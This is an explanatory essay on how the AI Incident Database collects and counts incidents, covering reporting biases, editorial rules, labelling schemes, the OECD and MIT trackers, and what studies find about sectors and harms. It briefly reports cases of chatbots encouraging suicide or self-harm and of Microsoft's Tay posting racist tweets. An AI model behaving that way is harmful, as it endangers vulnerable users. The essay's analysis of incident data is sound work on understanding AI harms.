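# What quantitative studies of the AI Incident Database show

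## How an event gets into the database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone, or nearly did. Anyone can report a case by sending in a news article or other document, and human editors sort the documents into numbered entries. Since the database opened in 2020, researchers have counted its entries by industry and by type of harm, and other writers have cited its yearly totals as evidence of a trend. How reliable those counts are depends on how an event becomes an entry.

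### Origins and terms

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, founded the AIID. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, traces the database back to "a humble spreadsheet" in 2018. The founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021), took two existing systems as models. The first was aviation, where investigators archive every accident and near-accident in a shared database. McGregor attributes part of the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970 to this practice. The second was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that assigns each known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. The AIID adopted CVE's numbering, but it could not adopt aviation's flight logs and expert investigations, and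 it relies mostly on press reports.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies, initially sponsored the database. A separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it, with McGregor as executive director. The database's About page lists just two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and McGregor.

The current *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The editors do not investigate whether the allegation is true. Deliberate misuse counts as well as malfunction, so a scam that uses a cloned voice qualifies even if the voice software worked perfectly. A near harm needs some outside interruption. For example, it is a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving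 dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

A report is a single document filed under an incident. An issue is a risk of harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has yet detected, such as a type of model's vulnerability to a theoretical attack, demonstrated in a paper. The database also includes issues, but not as incidents.

Incident 4 in the AI Incident Database shows how one incident can have many reports. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The entry holds 25 reports. The earliest are news stories from the first days after the crash. Others cover Uber's settlement with the family and the police finding that the safety driver had been streaming a television show, and the last is a magazine feature from 2022. The crash therefore adds one to a count of incidents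 but 25 to a count of reports.

### Six filters

Most harmful events never get this far. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters, and an event has to pass all of them:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and someone is able to notice it.
2. Attribution: someone recognises that AI had a part in it.
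3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up that report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definitions.

A fatal self-driving crash in the United States passes every filter easily. A death on a public road is hard to overlook. In the Tempe case, police told reporters almost at once that the car had been in autonomous mode, so the AI system's involvement was known early. Police and federal investigators then produced records, including video and phone data, and released many of them. Newspapers around the world covered the story in English, so any contributor who followed technology news was likely to see it. The crash also passed the last filter, because a death is clearly a harm and the car was driving itself.

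Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, so the pattern may well go unnoticed. Even a suspicious applicant may blame the bank or their own finances rather than a model. The lender has records but little reason to publish them, and no single applicant can afford to sue. If a local journalist did write about it, an AIID contributor would still have to find the article and be able to read it. In their example, no journalist does, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the problem.

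The scope filter could also keep this case from being counted as an incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for a specific event and to file a statistical disparity without identifiable cases as an issue. A careful study showing that the model disadvantaged thousands of people might therefore enter the database without adding to the incident count, unless it identified particular decisions or a traceable group of them. The rule makes sense for a catalogue of events, but it means that diffuse harms face an obstacle at the last stage of the process as well as the first.

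Many events fall between these two. Mengesha and colleagues put bias cases that reach the courts in the middle, along with terrorism-related incidents that governments keep quiet for national security. These rankings are judgements, and the paper contains no measured pass rates. It is hard to see how anyone could measure them for the first two filters, because events that nobody noticed can't be counted.

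As an invented example, suppose that 80% of 1,000 harmful events pass detection, 60% of those pass attribution, and the remaining four filters let through 70%, 50%, 50% and 90% of whatever reaches them. The number left falls from 1,000 to 800, 480, 336, 168, 84 and finally about 76. The recording probability (the chance that a harmful event ends up as an incident in the database) is therefore under 8%, even though no filter removes more than half of the events that reach it.

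Differences between kinds of event grow in the same way, which is what Mengesha and colleagues mean by writing that the biases "compound multiplicatively". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one kind of event has a 90% chance of passing each filter and another kind has a 50% chance. At any single filter, the first kind is only 1.8 times as likely to pass. After all six, 53% of the first kind and 1.6% of the second get in, a ratio of 34 to 1. If both kinds were equally common, a researcher counting entries would conclude that the first was 34 times as common as the second.

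### Who sends in the reports

The fifth filter, capture, depends on a small number of people. Mengesha and colleagues, including McGregor, report that the AIID had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Correspondence with contributors indicated that most submit articles they happen to read that describe an incident, rather than searching for incidents. Some search actively, using keyword alerts, and a few use language models or Google Translate to cover sources in other languages.

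Most of the reports come from one of the 123 named contributors. The AI Incident Database's contributor leaderboard shows the same 934 anonymous reports, so the two sets of figures must date from about the same time. It credits Atherton, the lead editor, with 3,336 reports, or 57% of all submissions. Khoa Lam, a former data editor, is next among the named contributors with 417, and the other 121 averaged fewer than ten each. Atherton also contributed 902 new incidents, roughly three in five of the total.

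In a 2021 paper, McGregor predicted that the incident covering the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which then had 18 reports, would have thousands once the public could submit them. Five years later, the database had received about 6,000 reports across all incidents.

When one person supplies more than half of the material, the number of new entries each month depends partly on how much time that person has. Topics the main contributors follow closely will also gain entries faster than others. Contributors sometimes add older events too. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page for 21 September 2026 listed two new entries about American police officers who used a licence-plate reader system to track women they knew. The source for one of them was a news story from October 2022. Adding two such similar cases within a few days, one of them almost four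 years old, suggests that somebody had been searching for them, though the page gives no reason for the timing. The same page listed an entry based on a Swiss article in German, so the database does include events reported in languages other than English.

Atherton and McGregor expect their own collection to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and they name editor capacity as one limit on coverage. They also warn researchers that a lack of records for a country or sector is not evidence that nothing happened there.

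### How large the database is

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database held over 750 incidents, with more than 3,000 reports, in September 2024. Incident numbers had reached 1253 by the end of October 2025, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), so the total was probably a little over 1,200. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. On 21 September 2026, the newest entry on the database's front page was Incident 1697, though this number is also not a total.

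The highest incident number differs from the total number of incidents because the numbers are identifiers. When editors find that two entries describe the same event, they retire one and redirect its number to the other. The retired number no longer counts toward the total, so the highest number somewhat exceeds the total. The gap seems to be small. The first new incident of May 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) is number 1471, close to the 1,460 incidents that Mengesha and colleagues counted that spring.

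Report totals are several times larger than incident totals and less consistent. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an MIT tracker that showed 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in March 2026, about four per incident. McGregor's slides from May give 6,173 reports. But the copy of the database that Mengesha and colleagues analysed had 6,787 reports for only 1,405 incidents, and they do not explain the difference. Part of it may come from reports filed as issues, which belong to no incident, and part from reports that editors attach to two incidents, which a program can easily count twice.

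Reports and incidents are easy to confuse. The "more than 1,000" entries that McGregor announced in a 2021 paper were reports. A reader who took them for incidents would think the database had hardly grown by 2025.

### The OECD's automated monitor

The AIID's best-known counterpart is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In spring 2026, when the AIID had 1,460 incidents, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the AIM. The OECD defines a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is roughly what the AIID calls an "issue".

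Software does nearly all of the AIM's work. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then label each group that mentions AI as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. They check the label against the individual articles, and the majority decides. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones in the collection and merges those it classifies as the same.

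The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* adds entries much faster than the AIID does. It listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards around 10 November 2026 and about 19,660 by early December, a rise of nearly 30 a day. The AIID added 79 incident numbers between the start of August and 21 September, or about three every two days.

The AIM has more entries than the AIID partly because its large news feed includes local news from places such as Korea, Hungary and Brazil that no AIID contributor is likely to read. The AIM also counts hazards, and its threshold for them is low. The December list includes a spy chief's speech about AI risks and an investor's warning of human extinction. Even without hazards, the AIM has more than six times as many incidents as the AIID.

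Much of what remains comes from how the software groups articles. It collects coverage of an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably end up as separate events. The Tempe crash, which was reported on over four years, could have produced several entries under that rule. Duplicates also occur within the four-day window. On 4 December 2026 the AIM listed the same fall in the price of Bitcoin twice, under two headlines.

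Mengesha and colleagues manually checked entries about chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm or fail to discourage it. For 2025, they found 77 matching entries among the AIM's US incidents. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, three individual cases remained. Their search of the AIID for the same year found 12 matching entries, six of which were individual cases.

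## How editors decide what counts as one incident

When a report reaches the AIID, an editor decides whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or describes no incident. Two editors could accept the same articles and count very different numbers of incidents.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* is the fullest account of these decisions, and was written by people who make them, including McGregor and Atherton. Two of their three co-authors, Heather Frase and Nikiforos Pittaras, each helped write one of the two labelling schemes that the paper examines. The team reviewed the roughly 750 incidents then in the database, picked out cases that were hard to settle under the editing rules, and sorted them into four overlapping kinds of difficulty. The paper explains how these difficulties can make a count wrong, but it does not measure how common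 each one is.

### Events without clear dates

For years the Dutch tax authority falsely accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that treated a second nationality as a risk factor. Paeth and colleagues use the scandal to illustrate unclear timing. The incident has no definite start because no one is certain when the discriminatory component entered the process. It also has no definite end, because many children went into foster care and families took on severe financial burdens, and such harms continue after the accusations stop.

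Incident 101 in the AI Incident Database, which covers the scandal, is dated 1 September 2018, so a chart of incidents per year puts the whole affair in 2018. But one article in the entry dates the start of the false accusations to 2013. Under the current guide by Atherton and McGregor, editors should date an ongoing episode from the first harm, which would move this one back about five years. The entry also extends beyond the scandal, as two of its six reports are mainly about a different system, a welfare algorithm used by the city of Rotterdam.

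The choice of unit matters even more than the date. The article that gives 2013 as the start puts the number of wrongly accused families at 26,000. The scandal adds one incident to the count if editors treat it as a single event, but 26,000 if they count each family. Counting families would raise the database's spring 2026 total from 1,460 incidents to 27,459, about 95% of them Dutch childcare cases. Counting individuals would change the figure again, because Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) refers to tens of thousands of parents and caregivers.

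The AIID counts the scandal once. That seems sensible for a catalogue, but it makes the incident total a count of episodes and a poor measure of how many people AI systems have harmed. Researchers who reuse the data often use the same rule. For example, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents from three databases with companies' disclosures to US investors. It followed the AIID in treating an event or ongoing episode, together with any later lawsuits, as one incident. It found that half of 1,901 incidents, each counted equally whether it had one victim or thousands, involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed.

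Disinformation campaigns are hard to separate into events. One AIID entry covers an alleged Kremlin-linked effort to spread AI-generated disinformation across Latin America, and another covers a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Atherton and McGregor now allow a campaign and a notable event within it to have separate entries, even if both are based on the same article. This helps people who search the database, but an operation that editors record both ways counts twice.

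### One fault, many failures

A commercial AI system can repeat the same failure many times, which Paeth and colleagues call multiplicity. Several of their examples involve Tesla cars, and each counts as one incident. In one, a car stopped suddenly in a tunnel and caused a multi-car pile-up. In another, the car's Autopilot software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A third covers a US regulator's investigation after more than a dozen fatal accidents. These accidents share an entry because reports of such investigations often group crashes together without enough detail to tell them apart.

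Chatbots make the problem much larger. If a hypothetical chatbot has 10 million users and seriously misleads one in every thousand, there are 10,000 cases, more than any editor could write up separately, and each could qualify as an incident if it led to harm. When Mengesha and colleagues tried to extract harm counts from the database, they found that some entries stand for hundreds of harms and others for one.

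The AIID's proposed solution was the "variant", which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. The paper gives the example of facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The AIID had received at least nine reports about these systems but had not accepted them as an incident, because none documented a particular misidentification. If reports of 500 misidentifications then arrived, editors would write one entry and list the other 499 cases beneath it as variants, instead of writing 500 entries as the old approach required.

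Each variant would have its own identifier, made up of the database's name, the incident number and a variant number, so AIID:37.2 would be variant 2 of Incident 37. A variant also needs no outside news report, which makes it easier to submit. In a blog post that December, McGregor and colleagues said they planned to begin with harmful text from generative models and hoped to collect enough examples for developers to use in safety tests. The database had just over 400 incidents at the time, and they expected the growth curve to "soon become vertical".

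The incident total took more than three years to reach 1,460, which is fast growth but far below the number of errors that chatbots make. There is also little sign that the remaining errors were recorded as variants. Two years after the proposal, Paeth and colleagues still described variants as a "potential way" to index repeated events and gave no count of them. The 2026 guide keeps the definition of a variant but lets editors create a new incident if grouping would hide distinct actors, places or institutional responses. The two September 2026 entries about police officers who tracked women with a licence-plate reader seem suited to grouping, yet each has its own incident number. Researchers therefore can't assume that the database treats repeated failures of one system consistently, either as one incident or as several.

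Software may help editors find the existing incident that a new report belongs to. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rank incidents by how closely their text matched a new report. The correct incident was in the top three for 98.2% of test reports. They have not tried the model in the editors' live workflow. Every test report already belonged to an incident, so the test did not measure whether the model could recognise a report of a new one.

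### Harm to society

Some alleged harms have no identifiable victim. Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which reportedly showed more content about election fraud to users who already doubted that the US election was legitimate. It is unclear whether seeing another such video harmed any viewer. Paeth and colleagues argue that the danger to society is considerable if one accepts that polarising political discourse is itself a harm. A reader who rejects that premise would not count the case as an incident, and more facts about YouTube would not settle the disagreement.

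In 2024, Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID chose to include such cases as incidents, but conceded that they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. The 2026 guide classes patterns without identifiable cases as issues, so the YouTube case might well not count as an incident if someone submitted it today. If older entries of this kind remain incidents while editors class new ones as issues, harm to society will appear to decline.

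An incident can be large without creating this difficulty. The Dutch scandal had thousands of victims and led the government to resign, but an investigator could in principle list every victim.

### Facts that are missing or unknowable

Editors work from public sources, which often omit the model involved, how its operator configured it, or how many people it affected. Paeth and colleagues distinguish information an editor merely lacks from information nobody can recover. A company may know more than a journalist, but its logs may be incomplete or destroyed. Customers can also modify a system in ways its developer never sees. Laws that require companies to report incidents would therefore fill only some of the gaps.

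Causation is even harder to judge. An AI system caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, and nobody can observe that alternative. At the checkpoints, for instance, human guards might have treated Palestinians just as badly without facial recognition. Under the Atherton and McGregor guide, inclusion depends on whether editors think the harm would "probably" have occurred in much the same way without AI. The guide also allows editors to reclassify or remove an incident if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, so the count for a past year can fall.

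Paeth and colleagues argue that records can be useful despite this much uncertainty. They point out that similar uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or computer security, and say databases should adopt methods that work despite it. This is a good argument for keeping the records, since engineers can learn from a crash even while its cause is in dispute. It is a weaker defence of the counts, because aviation has expert investigators and clear definitions. The AI Incident Database's own page on its criteria contrasts aviation's clear definitions with experts' long disagreement about what artificial intelligence is.

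### Two ways to label an incident

Researchers who want to know more than the number of incidents rely on taxonomies, which are fixed sets of questions that annotators answer about each incident. Paeth and colleagues examine two taxonomies that handle uncertainty differently.

The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which people usually cannot observe directly and which often depends on social norms. Annotators using the AI Incident Database's form first record whether tangible harm occurred, regardless of whether AI was involved. They then record whether the system was AI, with "maybe" as a permitted answer, and whether the technology has a clear link to the outcome. For the Dutch scandal, an annotator recorded both tangible (financial)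 harm and intangible harm.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is used to record the causes of incidents. Annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically, and mark each answer as "known" or "potential". For the Tesla that misread the moon, driving would be a known goal, but a gap in the training data might be only a potential cause. Annotators also save their reasoning and the passage they relied on, so that someone with better information can upgrade or downgrade the label later. Long episodes are hard to label here too, because a system may change several times while the harm continues.

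Paeth and colleagues found in applying these schemes that annotators will not fully agree. The CSET team refined its definitions, examples and questions over several rounds, which reduced the differences but did not remove them, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience. Later studies have measured the agreement between coders. Intangible harm was a particular problem because it is often impossible to tell whether the harm occurred or was only possible, so a total for intangible harms probably includes both actual and possible harm.

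The GMF taxonomy is designed to classify technical failures, which deliberate misuse often doesn't involve. Paeth and colleagues suggest that annotators can skip such cases. That is reasonable, but it leaves out a lot of the database. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident overview*, a language model classified about half of all AIID incidents as intentionally caused.

### How much of the database has labels

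At the time of the 2024 paper, annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 of just over 750 incidents (about 28%) and the GMF taxonomy to 188 (about 25%). The same labels would cover 15% and 13% of the 1,460 incidents recorded by spring 2026.

Paeth and colleagues do not describe selecting the 214 incidents at random from the 750, and they present the CSET labels as an illustration of what annotation can do. A random sample of that size could still represent the database fairly well, since a category that made up half of the database would usually make up between 44% and 56% of the sample. At its launch, an earlier edition of the CSET taxonomy covered every incident in the database, according to the AI Incident Database's *The first taxonomy of AI incidents*, but the collection was much smaller then.

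Even a representative sample from 2024 would be a poor guide to the database now, because the mix of incidents has changed. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident timeline* shows that incidents involving systems that generate video, voices or images have risen steeply since 2022, to around half of those reported. The share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Percentages from the 214 or 188 older hand-labelled incidents would therefore probably overstate technical failure and understate deepfakes and fraud if applied to the whole database.

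Language models have since labelled every incident under a different scheme, the MIT taxonomy, so coverage is no longer a problem. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* gives two reasons for automating the work: the number of reports may grow sharply, and software can relabel old incidents whenever a taxonomy changes. The totals still depend on which labels are counted. The model gave the Dutch scandal a primary label of unfair discrimination, with loss of human autonomy and lack of robustness as additional labels, and no person has corrected them. A chart of primary labels alone would include the case under discrimination but not under lack of robustness.

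## Which sectors and harms the studies find

Before software labelled the whole database, people had to read the incidents to find out where AI was causing harm. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (Wei and Zhou, 2022) was among the first studies to do this systematically. It describes the database before generative AI became common, though several of its results are less reliable than they appear.

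### An early study of 150 incidents

Wei and Zhou took their incidents mainly from the AIID, which had just over 400 by the end of 2022. They chose 150 "with detailed information", dated from 2010 to 2021. This selection probably favoured events that the press had covered heavily. They developed their categories as they read, and ended up with 13 application areas and 8 kinds of ethical issue.

Both authors coded the incidents independently. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 if coders agree completely and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. It averaged 0.94 across the 21 categories. It was only 0.44 for AI recruitment, because one coder put automated dismissals there and the other put them under AI supervision. An alpha that low would result if, for example, one coder put ten incidents in the category and the other put only three of those there.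 The published counts use only the first author's coding.

| Application area | Incidents | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent service robots | 31 | 1.00 |
| Language/vision models | 27 | 0.98 |
| Autonomous driving | 17 | 1.00 |
| Intelligent recommendation | 14 | 0.96 |
| Identity authentication | 14 | 1.00 |
| AI supervision (of employees) | 14 | 0.79 |
| Smart healthcare | 10 | 1.00 |
| AI recruitment | 10 | 0.44 |
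| Predictive policing | 5 | 1.00 |
| Smart finance | 4 | 1.00 |
| AI games | 2 | 1.00 |
| Smart home | 2 | 1.00 |
| AI education | 2 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores for games, smart homes and education mean little because each category has only two incidents. If one coder had missed one incident, alpha for that category would have fallen to about 0.66.

The 150 incidents have 186 ethical issue labels because an incident could raise several issues. Wei and Zhou report percentages of labels, so bad performance appears as 25.8%, although it affects 32% of incidents. The percentage of incidents is the one that measures how common a problem is.

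| Ethical issue | Incidents | Share of 186 labels | Share of 150 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate use (bad performance) | 48 | 25.8% | 32.0% |
| Racial discrimination | 38 | 20.4% | 25.3% |
| Physical safety | 32 | 17.2% | 21.3% |
| Unfair algorithm (evaluation) | 22 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Gender discrimination | 19 | 10.2% | 12.7% |
| Privacy | 12 | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Unethical (illegal) use | 11 | 5.9% | 7.3% |
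| Mental health | 4 | 2.2% | 2.7% |

The largest category, "inappropriate use", has a confusing name. It mostly covers cases where a system worked worse than its developers expected, as when robots slowed production at a Tesla factory, or where users did not know how to use it properly. Deliberate misuse comes under "unethical (illegal) use", near the bottom of the table.

The type of problem depends heavily on the type of system. Autonomous driving has only two kinds of issue, physical safety (14 labels) and bad performance (4). Self-driving cars and service robots together account for about two thirds of physical-safety labels. Among language and vision models, bad performance and racial discrimination have 10 labels each, followed by gender discrimination with 7.

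Wei and Zhou place 89 of the 150 incidents in the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and note that most AI companies are there. They class another 40 as "global", which leaves 21 for the rest of the world. They take the 40 global cases as a sign that AI failures are universal. But their example, gender bias in word embeddings (a standard technique for representing words as numbers), is global mainly because it has no particular location or victim. Under the current editing guide, it would probably be an issue rather than an incident.

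### Problems with the 2022 figures

The ranking of the top two areas depends on how chatbots are classified. Wei and Zhou count them as service robots, along with factory machines that injure workers, and name three chatbot examples. If those three were moved to language models, service robots would lose their lead, falling from 31 to 28, while language models would rise from 27 to as many as 30. The rise would be smaller if any of the three already had both labels. At most two can, because the area counts add up to 152 for 150 incidents, and if two do, the areas would tie at 28.

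The paper's labels are also hard to check, because most of its incident numbers that can be compared do not match the database's. In the paper, Incident 134 is a Facebook vision model that labelled videos of Black men "primate". In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 134* is a robot in a Chinese shopping centre that fell down an escalator and knocked people over. A few numbers do match, such as *Incident 30*, which is Tesla's factory robots in both.

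The paper's incident numbers differ from those in the AI Incident Database, and not by a constant amount. The word-embedding case is Incident 14 in the paper and Incident 12 in the database. A New Zealand passport checker's rejection of an Asian man's photo because his eyes were supposedly closed is Incident 46 in the paper and Incident 48 in the database, according to a copy of the early entries on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. Wei and Zhou may have numbered the cases themselves. At least one date also seems to differ. The paper's range begins in 2010, but it includes Amazon's demotion of books with gay themes, which the database dates to 2008.

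In Wei and Zhou's chart, incidents rise to a peak in 2016, fall until 2019 and are highest in 2020. They suggest that the 2016 peak may reflect the fast development of AI, and mention that year's news, including Google's AlphaGo program beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. They do not test this explanation, and there is no obvious reason why a Go match would lead to more harmful events.

The way editors filled the database may be a better explanation. In the Hugging Face copy, 11 of the first 48 incidents date from 2016 and 10 from 2017, and none is later than 2018, the year of McGregor's original spreadsheet. A list compiled around then would include many events from the previous few years. If editors then collected incidents less systematically until the database opened in 2020, the chart would dip in 2019 even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

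### Who responds after a harm

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accepted the criticism that press reports rarely contain enough technical detail for engineers to learn from. They instead used the database's reports to study how people and institutions react when AI causes harm.

Richards and colleagues downloaded all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database in March 2025. For each incident, they recorded which groups it harmed and whether the developer and the deployer (whoever put the system to use) were known. Since 2023, the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response to an incident. To study responses, Richards and colleagues read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents with at least one tagged report.

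The public, defined as people doing everyday things they can't opt out of, such as walking down a street or crossing a border, was the group most often harmed, in 39% of incidents. Users of the system were harmed in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, and an incident could harm more than one group. In almost 45% of incidents, the developer was also the deployer. In 9.4%, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and four fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes.

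Official responses were very rare. The AIID defines a response as a public, official statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for an incident. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five met that definition. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist and sexist tweets within a day of its release. Another came from the operator of a security robot that had run into a 16-month-old boy. These statements expressed a wish to learn and improve but gave no details of what would change. The other tagged reports mostly contained quotes companies gave journalists, often blaming a supplier or customer, or reactions from victims, parents and politicians.

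Richards and colleagues conclude that having a known responsible party does not make a response more likely and may make it less likely. Incidents where the developer and deployer are the same make up 45% of the database but only 33% of incidents with tagged responses. Incidents where both are unknown make up 9.4% of the database but 29% of incidents with tagged responses.

This comparison is weak evidence about whether companies answer for harms when people can identify them. The percentages work out to about 16 of 430 incidents with a tagged response where the developer and deployer were the same (4%), and about 14 of 90 where both were unknown (15%). But the rate for all the remaining incidents is also about 4%, so only the anonymous cases stand out. In those cases nobody knows who ought to respond, and the tags record other people's reactions. When fake nude images of students circulated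 at a New Jersey high school, for example, parents organised meetings, police investigated and legislators proposed new laws. The figures are good evidence that anonymous deepfakes can provoke a strong public reaction.

Richards and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that organisations get better responses than individual users. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay offended users, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened a formal investigation within a month. The suggestion is plausible, but two incidents several years apart could differ for many other reasons.

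### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label incidents across the whole AIID. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents, more than ten times as many as Wei and Zhou coded. The model sorts them into seven risk domains and 24 subdomains, and labels the cause, the purpose of the AI system and the severity of the harm.

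According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, malicious actors are now the largest domain of incidents, followed by AI system safety, failures and limitations. The most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake videos. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* put malicious actors at 35% of all incidents and system failures at 22%. For 2025 alone, the share for malicious actors was 57%.

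Of the 426 incidents with malicious actors in that version, 329 were in the subdomain "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". The definition on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page also includes plagiarism and the creation of humiliating or sexual images, so a pupil's fake nude of a classmate is in the same subdomain as the use of a cloned voice to steal money.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a scale for rating the severity of 13 types of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Ten are based on the CSET taxonomy, and the Tracker's developers added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The scale applies to single incidents, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

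According to the Tracker's pages, its labels agree with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. The published support is a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers classified ten incidents separately and then settled their differences, and the team compared eight language models' labels with the settled ones. Several models agreed with the settled labels on risk domain, cause and severity as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on all five sets of labels after the team improved the instructions.

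Ten incidents are far too few to establish this. Changing a single label moves the score for risk domain by 10 percentage points, and the team tested its improved instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to develop them. The human reviewers also agreed poorly on some labels, including severity, where their agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model could therefore match them and still be unreliable. In 2025, the AI Incident Database had reported that in spot checks of an earlier version, about 20% of severity ratings were one or two points away from a human's.

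Labels can also change between versions. The earlier version of the Tracker classed 35% of incidents as "high risk" under the EU's AI Act, and the current one classes 26% that way. The earlier version appears to have covered about 1,220 incidents, based on its other figures, so both percentages come to roughly 420. Either almost none of the 380 or so incidents added in between were high risk or, more likely, the software relabelled many of the old ones. The team had announced in June that it would reclassify the whole database with a new model and new instructions.

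The Tracker's developers warn that some labels will be wrong and that voluntary reporting biases the sample. They ask readers to treat patterns as indicative until further analysis confirms them. They still state on their front page that they have not completed a systematic validation study.

### New kinds of AI or new categories

Deliberate misuse has moved from near the bottom of the list to the top. Wei and Zhou found illegal or unethical use in 7% of incidents, while the Tracker places 35% in its malicious actors domain. Part of this gap comes from definitions, since the Tracker's domain also includes surveillance and state propaganda, which Wei and Zhou might have classified elsewhere.

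The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of incidents in the Tracker involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that someone caused intentionally. Definitions can't explain this trend, because the Tracker applies one set of labels to every year. Tools that generate convincing images, voices and video are the obvious explanation, but changes in what editors look for may also contribute. The AI Incident Database (2026) reports that in early 2026 its editor was searching news outlets and fact-checking services in south-eastern Europe for incidents missed earlier, and fact-checkers are likely to find many deepfakes.

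Robots and self-driving cars seem to have disappeared from the top of the list mainly because the categories changed. None of the Tracker's seven domains is about transport or robotics, and a car that crashes because it failed to see a fire engine would probably count as a lack of capability or robustness. Crashes have continued. Among incidents that harmed users, Richards and colleagues counted 41 involving Tesla crashes, whereas Wei and Zhou counted 17 for autonomous driving as a whole. But 41 of 962 is a much smaller share of the database than 17 of 150, so other kinds of incident have grown faster.

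It is harder to say whether discrimination has become less prominent. Wei and Zhou found racial discrimination in 38 incidents and gender discrimination in 19. Some incidents may have involved both, so between 25% and 38% involved at least one. An earlier run of the Tracker's labels put a smaller share, 22% (219 of 988 incidents), under discrimination and toxicity, even though that domain also includes toxic content. But Wei and Zhou counted every issue an incident raised, while the Tracker's domain totals count each incident once. This difference alone could make discrimination appear to have fallen.

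For mental health, both explanations probably apply. Wei and Zhou found only four mental health cases, including one involving a Reddit bot that ran on GPT-3, an early large language model. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have started talking to chatbots, and TIME reports that incidents involving human-computer interaction, including "ChatGPT psychosis", rose in 2025. The Tracker's separate rating for psychological harm also makes such cases easier to find.

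The clearest example of a new kind of harm comes from the workplace. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 286 workplace incidents among 1,256 in the AIID, and analysed the 214 that involved tasks they had surveyed workers about. They attribute 179 of these to AI systems with traits that workers did not want. The most common mismatch was a "basic" system where workers wanted a "precise" one, which often just means that the system made mistakes, so the result is less surprising than it sounds.

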